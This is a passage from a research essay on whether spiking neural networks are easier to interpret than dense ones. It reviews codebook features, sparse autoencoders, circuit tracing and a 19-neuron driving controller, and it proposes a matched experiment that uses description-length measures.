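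That last control matters because the product of two signals can look easier to interpret than either signal alone. Suppose neuron A responds to dogs and trumpets, and neuron B to bicycles and trumpets. The synapse between them strengthens only when both are active, so it responds to trumpets, or to a dog and a bicycle together, even though both neurons are still polysemantic. An analyst could multiply pairs of activations in a dense network and look for the same effect.

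There don't seem to be any independent tests of what the synapses mean. In CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), an outside developer trained a 25.3-million-parameter version, but only to check that it could learn and produce Polish text. In the Hugging Face discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, a user adapted the design to classify images but didn't test what the synapses mean, and the team said it planned to release code for the synapse experiments.

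### Discrete signals

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) describe an early attempt to make a language model's internal signals discrete. They gave each layer a list of fixed patterns, called codes, and replaced the layer's output with the sum of the few codes that matched it best. If a layer can use only one code at a time from a list of 10,000, its output carries about 13 bits, whereas an output of 128 numbers with 32 bits each could carry 4,096 bits.

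One test of codebooks used a finite state machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. A small language model received only the digits of the state numbers as input, so it had to infer the states. Its layers had 128 neurons, too few to give each combination of state and digit its own neuron. After training with codebooks, many codes each stood for one state. When such a code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's in several layers made the model predict as if the machine were in the other state.

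This comes close to what supporters of the state-machine view want from spiking networks, because an observer can read the network's state and change it. But the codes made the network much worse at its task. The original model followed the state machine's rules 96.8% of the time, while the model the researchers analyzed followed them 63.7% of the time. Random guessing would score 10%. Allowing 128 codes at once raised accuracy to 95.8%, but each state could then be a mixture of codes, which is harder to read.

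On ordinary text, a codebook model with 410 million parameters predicted about as well as a normal one with 160 million. But the codes gave useful control in a smaller model that writes children's stories. Switching on codes for dragons raised the share of stories that mentioned a dragon from 2.5% to 65%.

Later researchers mostly applied codebooks to models that were already trained. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains one on the activity of a language model with fixed weights. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) measured how often the words assigned to a code belonged to the same class, such as positive or negative reviews. The share was between 60% and 76%, compared with 50% by chance for two classes and 25% for four. The codes therefore carry information, but they are far from having a single meaning.

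*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tests discreteness more directly. Many features that a sparse autoencoder finds have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active, so the paper forces every feature to be fully on or off. The resulting features looked more interpretable, but they reproduced the model's activity less accurately, and more of them were on almost all the time without any clear meaning. After correcting for how often features were active, the ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better, so the information in the weak activations had apparently moved elsewhere.

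Some information also seems to depend on how strongly a unit is active. In OpenAI's bracket circuit, for example, the activation level of one channel represents the depth of a list. A spiking network would probably need a rate code or a timing code for this, which an analyst would then have to decode. Binary signals also did not keep explanations short in the networks of Kar and colleagues, where some needed 437 pixels.

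Storing the weights more coarsely doesn't make networks easier to read either. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model were rounded to 6 bits. None of the tracked features disappeared, but 48.7% became blurred, meaning they no longer matched the originals closely enough to count as the same features. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds that rounding increases the number of influential neurons in some smaller models and reduces it in some larger ones.

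### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The best-known very small brain-inspired network is a driving controller from Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. It has 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, according to Grosu in *Neural circuit policies*. Its layout imitates the worm's nervous system, with signals passing from sensory neurons through two intermediate groups to the motor neurons. The neurons don't spike. According to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), they follow differential equations in continuous time, much like the graded potentials of real worm neurons.

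AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Ramin Hasani on what made the network auditable. He said researchers could see which parts of the camera image it relied on, mainly the curbside and the horizon, and could identify every neuron's role in any driving decision. He considered this impossible for larger deep-learning models.

Small size makes interventions much easier to study. The 19 neurons have $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible subsets, so a computer could silence each subset in turn on a set of test drives. Researchers can't do that with a network of even a hundred neurons.

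But the 19-neuron controller works from 32 numbers that a much larger convolutional network computes from the camera image. An auditor might find that the car turned left because the seventh number was high, which explains little unless someone knows what that number means. Yuan (2020) reported that the complete system was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional model, but it still has far more than 19 neurons.

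It is also unclear how much the worm-like layout contributes. If all 19 neurons were connected to each other and to all 32 inputs, the controller would have 969 weights, still few enough to list on a couple of pages. An ordinary recurrent network of that size might be nearly as easy to audit. The eight-neuron sound-location network, which did spike, was similarly easy to explain.

### What spiking networks have to beat

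Tools for dense networks have improved, so a spiking network now has to be clearer than a dense network with those tools applied. Sparse autoencoders are the most common. *DUNE* (2026) tests three of them on one layer of a language model with 270 million parameters:

| What the analyst reads | Label score | Activity reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | 63.4 | 100% |
| Small autoencoder | 80.2 | 80.6% |
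| Medium autoencoder | 76.3 | 85.2% |
| Large autoencoder | 73.3 | 88.7% |

All three autoencoders produce features that are easier to label than neurons. But the easier the features are to label, the more of the model's activity they leave out, and the missing part may matter.

Circuit tracing goes further by showing how features produce an answer. It replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute, often a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can directly influence several later layers. It then graphs the features that led to one output. Gao and colleagues note that this has worked for a variety of behaviors in commercial models. But it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do, and the analyst needs a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. An earlier method that used autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands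 of connections to explain a behavior.

The stand-in can also match the model's outputs while getting the causes wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings are known. Suppose feature A switches on B, and B switches on C. A transcoder can represent this as A switching on both B and C directly, which gives the right output for every input. But silencing B turns off C in the real model, while the transcoder's explanation wrongly predicts that C will stay on.

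Researchers may not always need a sparse autoencoder to interpret a dense model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons in one type of layer give descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through those neurons. If this holds widely, spiking networks have less room to improve on dense ones than they would if dense neurons were hopelessly tangled.

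### The comparison that nobody has made

No study seems to have applied the same interpretability measure to spiking and ordinary dense networks that do the same task equally well. Li and colleagues compared closely matched pairs but measured how similar the networks were, not how easy they were to explain. Sotero and colleagues checked attribution scores in spiking and non-spiking models, but both kinds had hard thresholds.

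A good experiment would vary spikes and sparse activity separately, which takes four networks:

| | No limit on activity | Penalty on activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued signals | ordinary dense network | sparse network without spikes |
| Spikes | busy spiking network | sparse spiking network |

All four networks would have the same number of neurons and connections and learn from the same data. Researchers would train each one several times, starting from different random weights, and compare only networks whose accuracies differ by no more than, say, half a percentage point.

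A fifth network, an exact spiking conversion of the dense one, would test the measure itself. It has a spiking counterpart for every neuron in the dense network and gives the same answers. Once the analyst translates its spike times back into activations, a fair measure should give both networks the same score. If the scores differ, the measure reflects the format rather than what the network has learned.

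The first tasks should have known answers, such as locating sounds or following Tamkin's 100-state machine, and language would come next. *URCHIN* (2026) is a spiking language model for BabyLM, a challenge that limits how much text a model may learn from and supplies transformers as baselines. The spiking model and the transformers thus share a limit on training data, but researchers would still have to match how well they predict text. URCHIN scores the same in its fast parallel form as in the step-by-step form meant for low-power hardware, so researchers could run experiments on the fast one.

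Each network should get the same number of researcher hours, the same computing budget and the same labeling software. The software matters because the share of interpretable weights changed by up to 30 percentage points when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used different language models to write their rules. Analysts should also write down what they expect each ablation to do before they run it.

Zhang's comparison of pruned networks is a good template for finding the circuits. Zhang required each circuit to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, and compared circuits only when they did so equally well. Many networks rescale the activity in each layer to a standard size. When most of a layer is removed, this rescaling amplifies the weaker activity that remains, which can make a few nodes seem sufficient when they aren't. Zhang prevented this, and also used a dense network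 that got the same extra training without pruning as a further control.

Spiking networks would need a different kind of ablation. If a neuron fires in 7% of time steps, freezing it at its average would make it send 0.07 at every step, which a neuron with all-or-none spikes never does. Researchers could instead replace its spikes with those it produced for another input, and they should do the same in the dense networks to keep the comparison fair. Running the search on Drori's nonsense task would show whether it finds circuits that aren't there. A commenter on Drori's post also suggests removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of nodes, because a search that removes everything outside the circuit can pick nodes whose errors cancel out.

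The last measure is the length of the explanation. A fair version counts the explanation together with the corrections it needs:

$$\text{total length} = \text{bits in the explanation} + \text{bits to correct its errors}$$

Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 inputs. A 2,000-bit explanation that predicts 99% of its answers needs about 78 bits of corrections, for a total of 2,078. A 500-bit explanation that predicts 90% needs about 464 bits of corrections, so it is better, with a total of 964. But with 10,000 inputs, the long explanation is better, with a total of about 2,800 bits against 5,200 for the short one. The researchers would have to fix the number of inputs beforehand and describe all the networks in the same language. If a spiking network uses a timing code, the rules for reading it count toward the explanation's length.

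If the two sparse networks had equally short explanations, and both had shorter ones than the two busy networks, sparse activity would be the cause. Spiking would be a cause only if the spiking networks had shorter explanations than the non-spiking ones at the same level of activity. A first version of the experiment would be feasible. Five kinds of network, three tasks and five training runs make 75 networks. At OpenAI's pace of about one circuit per researcher per day, a team of five could explain one circuit in each network in about three weeks.
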